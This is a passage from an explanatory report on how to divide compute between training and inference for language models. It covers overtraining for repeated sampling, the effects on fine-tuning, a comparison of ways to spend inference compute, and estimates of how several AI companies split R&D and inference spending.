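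The team set the inference budget for its forecasts at 140 billion FLOP per token, the compute for one pass through the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Both approaches recommended much smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, with even more overtraining under the second. When the researchers held inference compute fixed and followed the Chinchilla recommendation, performance sometimes fell as training compute rose, because the recommended model kept growing and the fixed budget covered fewer samples.

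To test the formulas, the team fitted them to the 85 existing models and used them to predict the results of the overtrained models. The loss-based formula had a relative error of 2.8% and the accuracy-based one 8.4%. Both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

The table compares models directly by pass@k, without relying on either formula. Each model was trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and uses 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token at inference. The last four tasks are synthetic.

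| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
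| Causal common sense | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The overtrained model did better on every task, though on three of the benchmarks all the scores were below 2%. The comparison is cleanest on LAMBADA, where the larger model had trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and got two samples, while the smaller one had trained on about 3,100 and got 27. On five other tasks, the team chose the 901-million-parameter model as the baseline. At this training budget, it had trained on only about five tokens per parameter and got one sample. The gap on those tasks would probably be smaller against a model trained on closer to 20 tokens per parameter.

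Pass@k counts a question as solved if any sample is right, so the advantage carries over fully only to tasks where answers can be checked reliably. Scale is also a concern, because all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP of training, about 400,000 times more than any run in the data.

The objective also has separate limits for training and inference, so it does not show how to divide a single budget between them. It does not include the number of queries either. A developer could combine it with a forecast of demand by trying many splits of the budget, finding the best N, D and k for each, and multiplying the inference compute per query by the expected number of queries.

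Finally, the developer has to know the inference budget before training begins. The recommended amount of overtraining was fairly stable across the inference budgets tested, so a moderate error in the forecast may not matter much, but a larger one would. For example, the 37-million-parameter model was chosen because it could make 27 attempts within the inference budget, but a user who wants a single quick answer gets only one.

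### The effect on later fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues (2025) reported that overtrained language models are harder to fine-tune. To see whether this would cancel the advantage of overtraining, Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models for six passes over the training questions of three benchmarks. The best amount of overtraining fell but stayed well above the Chinchilla recommendation, and the best overtrained model still performed better in each comparison.

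The overtrained model's relative lead was sometimes much smaller after fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the overtrained model scored more than five times as high as the Chinchilla-optimal one before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% and the Chinchilla-optimal one 57.6%.

Test-time training also uses gradient steps, though usually far fewer and on much less data. A developer who overtrains a model for repeated sampling may therefore get weights that adapt poorly to updates during inference. Roberts and colleagues did not test this. If the problem is real, training the model to perform well after an update, as MAML and TTT-E2E do, might help. However, this would use some of the compute that overtraining was meant to save.

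### Choosing an inner loop for one task

Users of a trained model can put inference compute toward a longer context, more samples, longer reasoning or gradient steps. The table shows how much of each 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP would allow with an eight-billion-parameter model. The estimates are based on an assumed 2N FLOP for each token the model reads or writes and 6N for each training token, where N is the number of parameters. They leave out the extra compute for attention over long texts. The times are based on an assumed speed of 100 generated tokens per second.

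| Inner loop | Amount | Time | What later queries can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | 100,000 tokens read | Usually short, since the model reads tokens in parallel | Stored activations, while the context stays the same |
| More samples | 100 answers of 1,000 tokens | 10 seconds if they all run at once | A saved answer, if someone has checked it |
| Longer reasoning | One trace of 100,000 tokens | 17 minutes | The text, if someone saves it |
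| Gradient steps | 33,000 tokens of training | Depends on how many steps must run in sequence | The adapted weights |

Attention can change this comparison considerably. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page summarises a September 2026 test of how long models take to begin answering as their context grows. The delay grew with the square of the context length in two versions of GPT-5.6 and almost in proportion to it in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Doubling a long context would therefore roughly quadruple the wait with the GPT models and roughly double it with the Claude models.

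Reuse matters most when many questions concern the same material. One pass of training on a document takes about as much compute as reading it three times. If one pass is enough, and the model would otherwise reread the document for every question, training starts to save compute after three questions. Saka used 20 passes to teach a single invented fact, and at that rate training would start to save compute only after 60 questions. If the provider instead stores the activations from the first reading, the model does not have to reread the document, and training saves only memory and attention computation.

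The four methods also suit different needs. If a fact is missing from both the weights and the prompt, the model needs a longer context that includes it or training on it. Independent samples suit problems with easily checked answers, and longer reasoning suits problems in which one step depends on another. Zhao adds that a search over partial solutions needs its own budget, divided among exploring more branches, following each branch further and evaluating branches more carefully. Better evaluation makes the search less likely to abandon the branch that leads to the answer.

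Some tests have compared methods at equal compute. In Qu and colleagues' tests, voting over short answers could beat one long trace. In the TTT-Consolidate tests, gradient steps beat both extra samples and combining attempts in the prompt, but these tests used problems on which most or all of the initial attempts had failed, and they did not include long reasoning at the same budget.

Neither study compares all four methods on the same tasks with the same compute, so we cannot draw a general ranking from them. Any ranking would probably also depend on what each model's training prepared it for. For a task that recurs often, a developer can compare the methods on a few dozen examples, counting waiting time as well as FLOP.

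### What AI companies do

Epoch AI began its analysis of the split with a rough estimate that training a language model took about as much compute as a year of inference at OpenAI. At Altman's figure of 100 billion tokens a day, OpenAI would process about 36 trillion tokens a year. Language models at the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes about three times as much compute as an inference token.

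Later estimates are more direct. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of three other companies.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
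| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from their stock market listing documents. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

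OpenAI and Anthropic are within the range the rule predicts. Z.ai's share would require a slope of about 20, far above any measured value. Rapid growth is a more likely explanation. With a slope of 1, a company should spend as much on training a model as on running it. If it expects its inference spending to quadruple next year, it should spend four times its current inference spending on training now. Training would then be 80% of this year's spending, even though spending over the new model's life would be split evenly. Z.ai may also have had few paying users, since its revenue in that half-year was $27 million.

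The even split at OpenAI is weak evidence for the rule, because R&D covers much more than training models for release. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments instead of final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, final training took less than a quarter of the company's compute, and inference took at least twice as much. It is debatable whether experiments belong in T, because they improve later models but the studies behind the exchange rates did not count them. R&D also includes much inference, since the model generates its own attempts during reinforcement learning.

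The figures for 2026 show how fast compute spending is growing but not how companies divide it between training and inference. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

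Inference hardware is improving faster than raw compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the exchange rate between training and inference is constant, this is a reason to run more inference, but not to give it a larger share of spending.

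Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing faster than supply, and it expected a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and move everyday users to smaller ones. The rule assumes that a company can foresee such demand and train for it. A company that didn't foresee it has already fixed T for its current model, so until it trains another, it can only buy more chips, serve the model more efficiently, or limit how much its customers use.
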